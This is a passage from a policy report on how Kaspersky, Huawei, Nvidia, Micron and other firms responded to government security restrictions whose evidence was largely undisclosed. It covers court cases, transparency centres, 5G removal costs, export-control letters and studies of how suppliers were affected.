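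Kaspersky's proposals fell into three groups, one for each of the department's reasons. To address Russian jurisdiction, it offered to change its American operations and staffing. The department replied that this would do little unless Kaspersky severed the American business from the foreign one, because employees in Russia would still have access to the systems. Kaspersky also said that staff in Russia could see only data that could not be attributed to individuals. The department answered that this restriction was an internal policy, which the company's leaders could change at will and its engineers could get around.

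The last group of safeguards concerned malicious code. The department argued that Kaspersky wouldn't need to plant any, because it could tell Russian hackers which devices ran a vulnerable program, or fail to send a particular customer the update that would stop an attack.

According to Kaspersky (2024), a trusted third party could have verified its products, and the department based its decision on "theoretical concerns" instead of a proper evaluation. This complaint is partly justified. An independent reviewer who saw every update might notice if some American customers received different ones from everybody else, and the department didn't explain in its published text why that wouldn't work. It also noted that none of the data safeguards was "completely effective", a standard that hardly any safeguard could meet. But no reviewer could easily detect a private tip to the FSB about vulnerable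 computers. Every large antivirus company knows which computers are vulnerable, so the decisive difference was who could compel Kaspersky to share that knowledge.

### Leaving the United States

Kaspersky first responded on 21 June by saying that it would pursue "all legally available options". On 18 July, two days before the deadline, Kaspersky (2024) announced that it had stopped selling the banned products and would gradually close its American operations and eliminate its jobs there. It does not seem to have challenged the ban in court. Its case would have been weak, given its earlier defeats and the absence of classified evidence to object to.

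The department let Kaspersky keep updating existing customers' software until 29 September. It also exempted threat intelligence, training and consulting that were purely informational. Kaspersky said it would go on selling these, which fully complied with the restrictions. It also closed the transparency centre it had opened two years earlier in Woburn, Massachusetts.

In September 2024 Kaspersky transferred its existing customers to UltraAV, an antivirus product of the American company Pango. On many Windows computers the new program installed itself, and some users complained that they had never agreed to it. Kaspersky presumably wanted to avoid leaving people without antivirus software, but the swap supported the government's point by showing that the company could remotely replace the software on its customers' computers.

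### The German warning

Germany reached a similar view of the risk but chose a much milder measure. On 15 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended that users replace Kaspersky's antivirus software, but did not prohibit it. BSI said publicly that a Russian manufacturer might carry out attacks itself, be forced to attack against its will, or be used in someone else's operation without knowing it. Kaspersky (2022) said the decision was political and not based on a technical assessment.

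The company's German subsidiary sought an emergency order against the warning. The Cologne Administrative Court refused on 1 April, and a higher court upheld the refusal on 28 April, in a ruling that B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI* describes as final. In June, the Constitutional Court declined to hear Kaspersky's complaint. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022) explains that the company first had to take its main case through the ordinary courts. None of the three decisions followed a full trial.

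Kaspersky then lobbied to limit the BSI's power to issue warnings to cases where a software patch could fix the flaw, according to a March 2024 entry in the Lobbyregister, *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024). That would have ruled out warnings about a manufacturer's home country. A new German law did not go that far, but it requires the BSI to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient signs of danger.

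In January 2026 Kaspersky invoked the new law and demanded that the BSI withdraw its warning. *Kaspersky-Warnung*, a set of e-mails from Michels, the company's European public affairs director, quotes minutes of a BSI leadership meeting, which Kaspersky had obtained through a freedom of information request. According to the quoted minutes, one department head argued that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason and that the facts hadn't changed. Michels says that the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it. He also claims that the warning has cost Kaspersky and its partners a high nine-figure sum, and he threatens to sue for damages. Kaspersky is a party to the dispute and chose these passages from incomplete files, but if the quotations are accurate, the BSI kept the warning partly to protect its own reputation.

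Seeing the agency's internal reasoning strengthened Kaspersky's argument but did not get the warning lifted quickly. According to heise online's *Kaspersky*, the warning was still in place in February 2026 and was the only public product warning the BSI had ever issued. Michels emphasised that nearly four years had passed without an incident of the kind the BSI feared, but, as in the United States, a clean record was weak evidence against a prediction.

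### When relocation helps

Other governments have continued to restrict the software. In February 2025 Australia ordered its agencies to remove it. In June 2026 Ukraine added Kaspersky to a list of prohibited software, which grew from 40 entries to 416 (Сизов, 2026, *Держспецзв’язку розширила перелік забороненого програмного забезпечення та мережевого обладнання*). The list applies to systems that must meet the state's information security rules.

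The transparency measures were cheap and may still have been worth the money, though there is no good way to tell how many customers they kept. Kaspersky reported that sales bookings grew by 11% in 2023, and Michels says that Spain's national cryptology centre has approved some Kaspersky products for the "high" security category. Governments have reached very different conclusions about the company, and Swiss data centres and code reviews could plausibly persuade those that are undecided.

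Relocation works best when a government is worried about where a firm keeps its data. Moving a server protects it from wiretaps and raids in the original country and puts it under another country's privacy law. Moving helps much less when the government is worried about who controls the company, because owners and engineers can usually reach a server from anywhere. Before relocating, a firm could ask officials whether they would lift the restriction if every server moved but the owners and staff stayed the same. American officials would almost certainly have refused to do this for Kaspersky.

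The company is now moving its legal domicile too. *"Лаборатория Касперского" переводит зарубежные "дочки" в Дубай* (Кондратьева, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Dubai company, Investikas Holding, replaced a London one as owner of the Swiss, French and Czech subsidiaries. Eugene Kaspersky holds 92% of a new Russian company with almost the same name. If he also controls the Dubai company, the restructuring will do little to reassure Washington. A month after the transfer, Kaspersky's VPN and password manager failed worldwide for days. The company blamed technical problems, but *Kaspersky's VPN and password manager went dark for days worldwide* (Amir, 2026) reports that the timing raised questions about drone strikes on Russian data centres. If those strikes were the cause, some of Kaspersky's services still depended on data centres in Russia.

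Even a change of control may not protect a company from a ban. Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with Russian roots, left Russia in early 2022 and later passed to a Swedish buyer, according to CNews' *Бегство из России не помогло. Власти США запретили софт Acronis* (2026). DHS still banned its products from federal systems in October 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DHS bans Swiss cyber firm from federal systems* (2026). Officials had been scrutinising the company under several administrations, according to sources cited in DiMolfetta's *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* (2026). They may have thought that some Russian influence survived the sale, perhaps through employees or older code. A company that leaves a distrusted country may also have to show that it has cut these ties, which is hard if officials won't say which ones worry them.

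## Huawei: resisting exclusion from 5G networks

Huawei let outsiders inspect its code long before Kaspersky did. From about 2018, the United States urged its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, warning that China could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. The allies that agreed varied widely in how much they told their citizens about their reasons, so Huawei's case is a rough test of whether disclosure makes a firm resist less.

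In Europe these restrictions mostly bind the telecoms operators that buy the equipment, so Huawei could fight the restrictions through its customers as well as on its own behalf.

### Britain: published flaws and an American rule

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei owned and paid for it, but its staff held British security clearance and examined the source code of products meant for British networks. In 2014 the government added an oversight board led by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The board, which included people from Huawei, published a report every year from 2015.

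The reports were unusually specific. The 2019 edition describes software for a 4G base station that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, along with 304 partial copies of 14 versions. When someone finds a flaw in an old version, engineers have to fix every copy that contains it, and they will probably miss some. The examiners also couldn't be confident that the code they had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software didn't give consistent results.

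The board blamed the defects on poor engineering and said it did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. It could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk in the long term. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The board replied that it had seen no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2020 that American officials had given Britain and Germany secret intelligence in late 2019 about Huawei's ability to enter networks covertly through access points built for police wiretaps. Huawei denied the allegation. Neither this intelligence nor the published flaws had led Britain to impose a full ban in January 2020, when it decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the outer parts of its 5G networks but excluded it from the most sensitive parts.

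British policy changed after the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules in May 2020. Foreign factories that used American equipment now needed a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its products around unfamiliar components, which British examiners could not adequately check. On 14 July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

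This reason was entirely public, but it may not have been the only one. Nearly 40 Conservative MPs had already rebelled over Huawei in March, and relations with China were worsening over Hong Kong. The American rule gave ministers a technical ground for a decision that many in their party already wanted. Huawei said the ban was about American trade policy, not security, and asked the government to reconsider. It does not seem to have sued.

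### Sweden: two defeats in court and a treaty claim

In October 2020, Sweden's telecoms regulator, PTS, set conditions for a 5G licence auction that barred bidders from installing Huawei equipment in important parts of the new networks and required them to remove existing Huawei equipment by 1 January 2025. PTS relied on advice from the security service and the armed forces. The security service said publicly that China was one of the greatest threats to Sweden, but it published nothing like the British technical reports.

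Huawei went to court within weeks. A Stockholm court suspended the auction conditions in November 2020, a higher court restored them in December, and PTS held the auction on 19 January 2021, ten weeks late. Huawei then lost on the merits in June 2021. The judges deferred heavily to the security service and the armed forces, reasoning that only they had a complete picture of the threats to the country. An appeals court upheld the ban a year later, as TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network* reports.

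In January 2022, while the appeal was pending, Huawei also filed a claim against Sweden under a 1982 investment treaty between China and Sweden. It did so at the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei takes Sweden to court following 5G ban* (2022), the company said that Sweden had discriminated against it and significantly harmed its investment. In its *Request for Arbitration*, Huawei seeks compensation for the full amount of its losses, so a win would probably bring money but not readmission to the market.

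Sweden answered that the treaty did not cover Huawei, partly because the Chinese parent holds its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company. It asked the arbitrators to rule on that question first, which could have ended the case early. They refused because Sweden's objections overlapped too much with the merits, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023). The latest step recorded in the International Arbitration Database's *Huawei v Sweden* is a procedural order of July 2023.

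### Germany: a compromise that may not last

Germany had much more Huawei equipment to remove. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Huawei supplied 59% of the country's 5G radio equipment. China's ambassador had warned in 2019 that excluding Huawei would have consequences, and pointed to the millions of German cars sold in China.

In July 2024 Germany's Interior Ministry reached agreements with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica's German business. The operators would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the networks by the end of 2029. Antennas and base stations could stay. Huawei complained that nobody had produced specific evidence of a risk, but the deal let it keep a large part of its business in Germany.

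In November 2026, Handelsblatt reported that the Federal Network Agency was considering classing 5G base stations as especially sensitive for the first time (cited in Semlali, 2026, *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*). If it does, the operators may have to replace the equipment that the 2024 agreements let them keep. Huawei was not a party to those agreements, so it has little basis for holding the government to them.

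### The European Union's proposals

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Under the draft, the Commission could designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks and treat suppliers with ties to them as high-risk. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that once a list of high-risk suppliers was published, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. Huawei objected that excluding suppliers based on country of origin rather than facts or technical standards would breach the EU's own principles of fairness and proportionality.

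In late November, member states reportedly dropped the country designations because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. According to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), the power to ban equipment from individual companies remains, and the EU is still trying to remove Huawei from critical systems. If Huawei ends up in court, the change might help it somewhat, since a decision about one company presumably needs reasons specific to that company.

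Estonia restricted the use of Huawei equipment by a local operator, Elisa Eesti, which challenged the decision in a Tallinn court. The case is now pending at the EU's Court of Justice. On 19 March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the judges, concluded that governments may exclude equipment because of who made it. But the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026) says that they must specifically assess the equipment and its intended use, and that a general suspicion is not enough. National authorities may draw on risk assessments by EU bodies, which makes this requirement easier to meet. The opinion does not bind the Court.

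European law may also give a restricted firm better access to secret reasons than American law does. In *ZZ* (2013), the Court held that a person excluded from a country on security grounds must at least learn the essence of those grounds. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes a new judgment that reinforces this right in a Hungarian case where officials had relied on classified findings that neither the person nor the immigration authority could see. These cases are about individuals facing measures such as expulsion, so it isn't clear how much they would help a supplier whose customers receive the order.

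### Demands for proof, promises and self-supply

Huawei's most consistent public response was to ask for evidence. Guo Ping, then its rotating chairman, told a trade fair in Barcelona in February 2019 that the United States had "no evidence, nothing". This response was effective against claims about backdoors, for which no government has published proof. But it did little to rebut predictions about what Huawei might do in the future, just as Kaspersky's clean record did little to rebut similar predictions about Kaspersky.

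American prosecutors eventually proved other misconduct in open court. In November 2026 a jury convicted Huawei of bank fraud and of conspiring to steal trade secrets and break sanctions, but acquitted it of operating as a criminal organisation, according to Evertiq's *Huawei fälls för stöld av affärshemligheter, men frias från huvudanklagelsen* (2026). None of the convictions was for spying through network equipment, but they give governments another reason to distrust the company's assurances.

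Huawei offered many assurances. In May 2019 its chairman, Liang Hua, said in London that the company was willing to sign "no-spy agreements" with governments, including Britain's. Such a promise would have been as hard to verify as TikTok's safeguards.

The company also hired lobbyists, and its reported spending on federal lobbying in the United States rose from $165,000 in 2018 to almost $3 million in 2019. Its lobbying in Brussels may have hurt the company. Belgian police carried out raids in March 2025 over suspected bribery of members of the European Parliament on Huawei's behalf, and the European Commission told its staff to stop meeting the company's lobbyists. Huawei said it had zero tolerance for corruption.

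Huawei's most expensive responses were to American export controls, which threatened its products everywhere. It built up stocks of chips and components, and its inventories grew from 97 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167 billion (about $24 billion) a year later. This delayed the effects of the controls, but the stocks would eventually run out.

In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of dealers and a company backed by the city of Shenzhen. Reuters had reported an expected price of about 100 billion yuan. Honor had been shipping around 70 million phones a year and could not survive without chips. Huawei kept no shares, and within months Honor was again doing business with American suppliers such as Qualcomm. No government had ordered the sale. Huawei gave up Honor so that the restriction would no longer apply to it, whereas ByteDance spent years trying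 to keep TikTok.

Huawei's revenue still fell by 29% in 2021, to 637 billion yuan, but recovered to 862 billion in 2024, a little below the 2020 record. Over the same period the company replaced much of what it could no longer buy. It developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, after losing access to Google's services, and in August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Annual research spending rose from 132 billion yuan in 2019 to 180 billion in 2024, or about 21% of revenue. Few firms could afford to spend this much, and even fewer have a home market as large as China's to sell to while they develop replacements.

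### Operators: delay, cost claims and compensation

Operators had a financial reason to resist Huawei's removal, whether or not they believed it was innocent, because they would pay for the replacement. In Britain, BT's chief executive said days before the July 2020 decision that he would ideally want seven years to take Huawei out of 5G, and the government allowed a little more than seven. BT estimated its costs at about £500 million. In 2022 ministers also extended the deadline for removing Huawei from network cores by eleven months, to the end of 2023.

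The European proposal has provoked wider opposition. The chief executives of 17 operators warned that it could divert money from building 5G and 6G networks and disrupt services, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). Seyfferth's *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* (2026) reports that Deutsche Telekom urged the German government to resist it. In Austria, Drei estimated that large-scale replacement would cost several hundred million euros, and Magenta said its regulator had already approved the components in question, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026). Science and Technology Daily and Xinhua are Chinese state media with an interest in reporting such complaints, though the complaints come from the operators themselves.

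In July 2026 the research arm of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, said that removing Chinese equipment would cost the EU up to $46 billion (€40 billion). *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang 2026) described this as roughly three times the European Commission's estimate.

Much of that gap seems to come from counting different networks. Sputnik's *欧盟拒绝使用中国电信设备或致欧盟损失达400亿欧元* (2026) breaks down the GSMA figures, attributing €16–22 billion to mobile networks and the rest to fixed and transmission networks. It puts the Commission's estimate, which covers only mobile networks, at €3–4 billion a year for three years. That totals €9–12 billion, so the GSMA's mobile figure is a little less than twice as high. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its breakdown fits the totals reported elsewhere.

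The GSMA also has a conflict of interest. Iain Morris, an editor at the trade publication Light Reading, argues that Huawei is one of the GSMA's main sources of money because it is among the largest exhibitors at the association's annual congress. Huawei denies any part in the report, and Morris accepts that the report could still be right, according to Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa*.

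Some operators have asked the state to pay. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m* (Xu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a court ordered the Danish government to give TDC NET about $12 million because the forced removal of Huawei equipment from its network went beyond regulation. Ćapeta's opinion is less favourable to operators. She thinks EU law treats such an order as a limit on how operators use their property, which normally requires compensation only if the burden is disproportionately heavy. The United States subsidised removal by small carriers, but Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion of the roughly $5 billion in approved costs. It provided the rest in December 2024, and in the meantime many carriers said they couldn't afford to finish.

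### Did more disclosure bring less resistance?

| Country | What officials made public | Restriction | Huawei's main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Annual technical findings and the reasoning for the ban | Full removal from 5G by the end of 2027 | Repair programme, then protests |
| Sweden | General warnings about China | Removal from new 5G networks by January 2025 | Lawsuits and a treaty claim |
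| Germany | General warnings about dependence and sabotage | Partial removal by 2026 and 2029 | Protests and demands for evidence |

Huawei didn't sue in Britain, which disclosed the most, but Sweden disclosed much less and still faces a claim. Huawei also sued in Portugal in 2023 over a cybersecurity council's decision that effectively barred it from 5G. These cases weakly support the idea that firms fight harder when they can't see the evidence.

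Germany doesn't fit this pattern well. Its officials published no technical case comparable to Britain's, yet Huawei didn't go to court, probably because the 2024 compromise let it keep so much of its business there. The kind of claim Huawei brought against Sweden would also have been very difficult to bring against Britain, whose 1986 investment treaty with China only allows arbitration over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. Huawei may also have wanted to protect its remaining British business, which included offices and research sites.

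Market share and cost explain the operators' behaviour better than the amount of evidence governments disclosed. Operators with thousands of Chinese base stations asked for more time and money whether governments had published a lot of evidence or almost none, since disclosure would not have reduced the cost of replacing the equipment.

Chinese government pressure complicates the comparison further. After the Swedish ban, Ericsson's share of a major China Mobile contract fell from about 11% to 2%. Ericsson's chief executive criticised the ban, even though it had removed his biggest competitor. In November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry called on European countries to correct their "erroneous practices", according to Xinhua's *China voices serious concern over certain EU countries' ban on Chinese equipment* (2026). Governments that fear retaliation may soften a restriction and say less about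 the reasons for it, so secrecy could look harmless because it coincides with milder restrictions.

A comparison within Britain avoids some of these problems. Huawei accepted many of the specific faults that the oversight board published and promised money to fix them, but it called the decision political when ministers ordered its removal because of American chip rules. This fits the earlier point that a firm can respond constructively to a technical finding but not to a problem outside its control. However, Huawei could keep selling after the board's criticism but lost its British 5G business after the ban, and it would probably have objected to the ban however much evidence ministers had shown it.

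## Chip export controls: company filings and statistical studies

The US restrictions that cut Huawei off from advanced chips legally bound its suppliers. American chip firms have since received more such restrictions, some in private letters. Officials did not accuse these firms of wrongdoing but worried about what Chinese customers might do with the products, so the firms had little to deny and mostly argued about the cost. Their securities filings also include dates and amounts that are missing from many other cases of undisclosed evidence.

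### How an is-informed letter works

The main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department's regulations extend this power to military uses and supercomputers. Just Security also says the June 2026 order to Anthropic most likely rested on the Act.

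The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends the letter to an individual company. The letter can cover products that aren't on any public control list, and it can take effect immediately. According to Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), BIS treats a breach of the letter like a breach of any other licence requirement, but the letter binds only its recipient. A lawyer complained to Export Compliance Daily (2023) that a company might receive a letter when its competitor doesn't.

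The letters state a conclusion about risk but not the evidence for it. In April 2025, officials told Nvidia that its H20 chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). A month later, BIS told the design-software company Cadence that its exports posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China. A recipient therefore knows what it must stop selling, and often the exact technical limit, but cannot check the predicted risk.

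Recipients seem free to discuss the letters, whereas Apple reportedly received a British notice that it could not discuss. BIS may also publish its reasoning later. It sent letters to chip companies in August 2022 and issued a public rule on 7 October, six weeks after Nvidia received its letter. The main advantage of private letters in that case was probably speed, since a proposed rule would have given Chinese customers time to stockpile chips.

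A recipient has little chance in court because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that Xiaomi and WuXi AppTec used to get their listings suspended. Chip companies could still bring a constitutional claim, but they need future licences from the department they would be suing, and none of those discussed here seems to have tried.

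### What the companies told investors

| Company | Learned of the restriction | Disclosed it | Products | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 26 August 2022 | 31 August 2022 | A100, H100 and similar chips | About $400 million of quarterly sales at risk |
| Nvidia | 9 April 2025 | 15 April 2025 | H20 and similar chips | $4.5 billion charge |
| AMD | By 15 April 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | MI308 | About $800 million charge |
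| Synopsys | 29 May 2025 | 29 May 2025 | Chip-design software | Financial forecasts suspended |

Nvidia published a sales forecast two days before the August 2022 letter arrived. Converge Digest (2022) reported that the letter also covered any future chip roughly as powerful as the A100, and that Nvidia warned it might have to move some operations out of China.

Nvidia won some relief within a week. On 1 September it announced that the government would let it keep developing the H100 in China and supporting American customers of the A100 from there for a limited time. BNN Bloomberg (2022) noted that the filing mentioned no licences for Chinese customers. The shares still had their biggest fall within a day since March 2020. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales will restrict China’s* (McGregor, 2022) reported that the restrictions also covered AMD.

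The 2025 restrictions were far more expensive. Nvidia first estimated a $5.5 billion charge for H20 chips it could no longer sell and components it had agreed to buy, but the final charge was $4.5 billion. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) said it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the new requirement and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion.

AMD (2025) said it would apply for licences but could not be sure of getting them. Its shares closed down more than 7%, according to NBC Miami. In its second-quarter results, AMD (2025) reported about $800 million in charges and an operating loss of $134 million. It would have made an operating profit without the charges, and it still had net income of $872 million.

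Both companies disclosed the 2025 restrictions under "Other Events", a heading for news that a company may report but doesn't have to. They still had a strong reason to report them, because investors can sue over a forecast that managers know to be out of date. Private companies, and listed companies that lose only minor sales, have less reason to disclose a letter imposing restrictions, so the publicly known letters probably cost companies more than the average letter does.

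BIS had typically used these letters to restrict sales to named customers or destinations, but in May 2025 it required the design-software companies Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens to get licences before sending certain software to anyone in China. Customers there could keep using installed copies but couldn't receive updates. Synopsys (2025) disclosed its letter the day it arrived and withdrew its forecasts for the quarter and the year.

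Synopsys also told staff in China to stop sales, services and new orders until it received clarification, according to RTHK's *Chip design firm Synopsys forced to stop Chinese sales* (2025). The company may have temporarily overcomplied, since the letters to its competitors covered only some categories of software and technology. Halting sales is a sensible reaction to an unclear order that takes effect immediately, because a company can resume sales more easily than it can undo an illegal export.

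The restriction lasted 34 days. Synopsys (2025) announced that a second letter rescinded it on 2 July, effective immediately. Kirkland had linked the letters to American negotiations with China over rare earth minerals, and had said the government might withdraw them if relations improved. The risk of military use can hardly have disappeared in five weeks, so the letters were probably at least partly a bargaining tool.

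This matters for the earlier model of willing compliance because companies that see a government withdraw a security finding as part of a trade deal have reason to trust the next one less. The software firms still obeyed, presumably because the penalties for illegal exports were reason enough, whatever they believed.

### Chips designed to fall below the line

Nvidia's redesigned chips are the clearest example of partial compliance in this report's cases. Nvidia already mentioned "alternative product offerings" that Chinese customers might accept in its first filing, in August 2022. It then released the A800, a version of the A100 with a slower connection between chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600), and later the H800, a modified H100. In October 2023 the government changed the thresholds to cover both chips.

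Nvidia made the H20 in response to the new thresholds. Under the 2023 rule, a chip's score was its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The H20 could perform 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score was 296 × 8 = 2,368, below the relevant threshold of 2,400. The H100's score is more than six times the H20's.

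The score doesn't measure how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which the H20 did faster than the H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished AI model can generate text, so the H20 was better at running models than its score suggested. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that the thresholds ignored memory size and bandwidth. The April 2025 letter to Nvidia closed this gap by covering any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth. AMD had also designed its MI308 to meet the earlier limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes $800M haircut as US gov't cuts off China's AI GPU* (2025).

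The redesigns can be defended as lawful adaptation because the government set a numerical limit and the companies sold products that fell below it. Officials knew about the redesigns and could change the limit, as they did in 2023 and 2025. In a May 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia rejects as "incorrect" the allegation that it satisfies the letter of the rules but not their "spirit". A company can't easily comply with the spirit of a rule if it has to guess what officials are worried about.

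Critics argue that the redesigns defeated the purpose of the controls. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, point out that the Chinese company Tencent used H20s to power Hunyuan-Large, one of China's leading AI models at the time. They attribute this partly to better software, so their example doesn't show that the redesign alone undid the controls. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to stay within the limits, she would restrict it the very next day, but Nvidia sold the H20 for more than a year.

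The export rules published by BIS also forbid any action taken "with intent to evade" them. Nvidia clearly intended to keep selling in China, but selling a chip that the rules allow is hard to call evasion, and officials responded by changing the limits. The redesigns were probably lawful, but they weakened the policy. Officials could have reduced the problem by restricting memory speed earlier, without disclosing any intelligence.

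Partial compliance was lucrative for Nvidia while it lasted, but it left the company exposed to further restrictions. Business Standard cites an estimate that the H20 brought in $12 billion to $15 billion in a year, several times the later write-down, though revenue isn't profit. Manufacturers could sell unsold A100s in other countries, but few customers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip like the H20, so the next restriction left Nvidia with stock that was hard to sell.

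In September 2025 Chinese antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. They said this broke promises Nvidia had made when it bought the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia said in its May 2026 filing that it can't produce a competitive data-centre chip for China that both governments will approve.

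### Lobbying for licences

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued publicly that export controls would help Chinese chipmakers and shut American companies out of the market. Another Nvidia executive told investors that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy", according to Fortune (2025). Huang met President Trump in July 2025, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised licences for its H20 chip.

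The government began granting licences in August. Officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, but never published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under these licences, according to its annual report for the year to January 2026. From February 2026 the government also allowed small shipments of the more powerful H200 to particular Chinese customers. Those chips must pass through the United States for inspection and incur a 25% tariff there. Nvidia had earned nothing from these shipments by the end of April.

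The lobbying may have helped to change American policy, though trade negotiations with China were going on at the same time. It did little for sales, partly because Beijing was discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips. After members of Congress proposed mandatory tracking features, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. In November 2026 Nvidia assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

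Nvidia could afford this because demand elsewhere was so strong that its total revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about double the year before. The filings are a less reliable guide to where chips end up. In the quarter Fortune described, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion, but Nvidia said their products almost always went to other countries. Chinese companies can also use chips in overseas data centres, which figures for sales to China don't include.

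### Micron in China

China restricted purchases from the American memory-chip maker Micron in 2023 while publishing almost no evidence. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced a review on 31 March. On 21 May it said that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It didn't publish the technical basis for this finding or specify which products had which flaws.

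Micron's finance chief said the next day that the company didn't know what the concerns were, and that no customer had complained about security. He expected the company to lose between a low and a high single-digit percentage of its revenue. By mid-June, Micron said that about half of its sales to companies based in China were at risk, equivalent to a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.

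Micron took a conciliatory approach, announcing on the same day as the new estimate that it would invest 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in its chip-packaging plant in Xi'an. In November 2023 China's commerce minister met Micron's chief executive and welcomed further investment. But the ban stayed in place, and in October 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China. According to the report, it would still sell to Chinese carmakers and phone companies, and to Chinese customers with data centres abroad. Mainland China still provided about 12% of Micron's revenue in its latest financial year.

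Without the details, Micron could neither fix the alleged flaws nor show that they didn't exist. Disclosure might not have saved its server business, however. The decision came seven months after Washington's sweeping chip controls, and many observers saw it as retaliation, in which case fixing the flaws might not have ended the ban.

### What statistical studies measure

Filings describe a few large companies, but economists have looked for effects across many more. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had added to one of three public lists. The best known of these, the Entity List, names organisations that exporters can supply only with a licence. The researchers compiled the names of 732 Chinese organisations on the lists by hand and matched them with data on companies' customers, share prices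 and accounts.

The share-price analysis covered 156 affected suppliers between 2010 and 2022. The sales and employment analysis covered 655 companies, 126 of them affected. The researchers compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers, from three years before a listing to three years after.

| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
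|---|---|
| Share price, over about 20 trading days | −2.5% |
| Market value, average supplier | −$857 million |
| Market value, all affected suppliers | −$130 billion |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Number of employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Relationships ended with unlisted Chinese customers | +50% to +75% |
| New Chinese customers | −60% to −68% |

The estimates for unlisted customers are the most relevant here because they seem to show overcompliance. Suppliers stopped dealing with Chinese companies they could still legally serve. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further restrictions, or worried that an unlisted customer might pass goods on to a listed one. The base was low, though, with affected suppliers ending an average of about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years.

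The suppliers didn't replace the lost business with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. The listed Chinese companies adapted better by finding new suppliers in China. Revenue also rose at non-American companies that already supplied them. Nvidia's growth since 2022 is therefore unusual, and a typical supplier would probably find a similar restriction harder to absorb.

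The size of the losses is less certain than it appears in the table. For a slightly different window around the announcement, the 95% interval for the fall in share prices runs from 1.5% to 3.8%. The $130 billion total is the average loss multiplied by the number of suppliers. For the sales and employment estimates, the researchers left out 17 suppliers whose first restriction wasn't the one that hurt their share price most. This may exaggerate the typical effect, although they say including those suppliers gives similar but noisier results.

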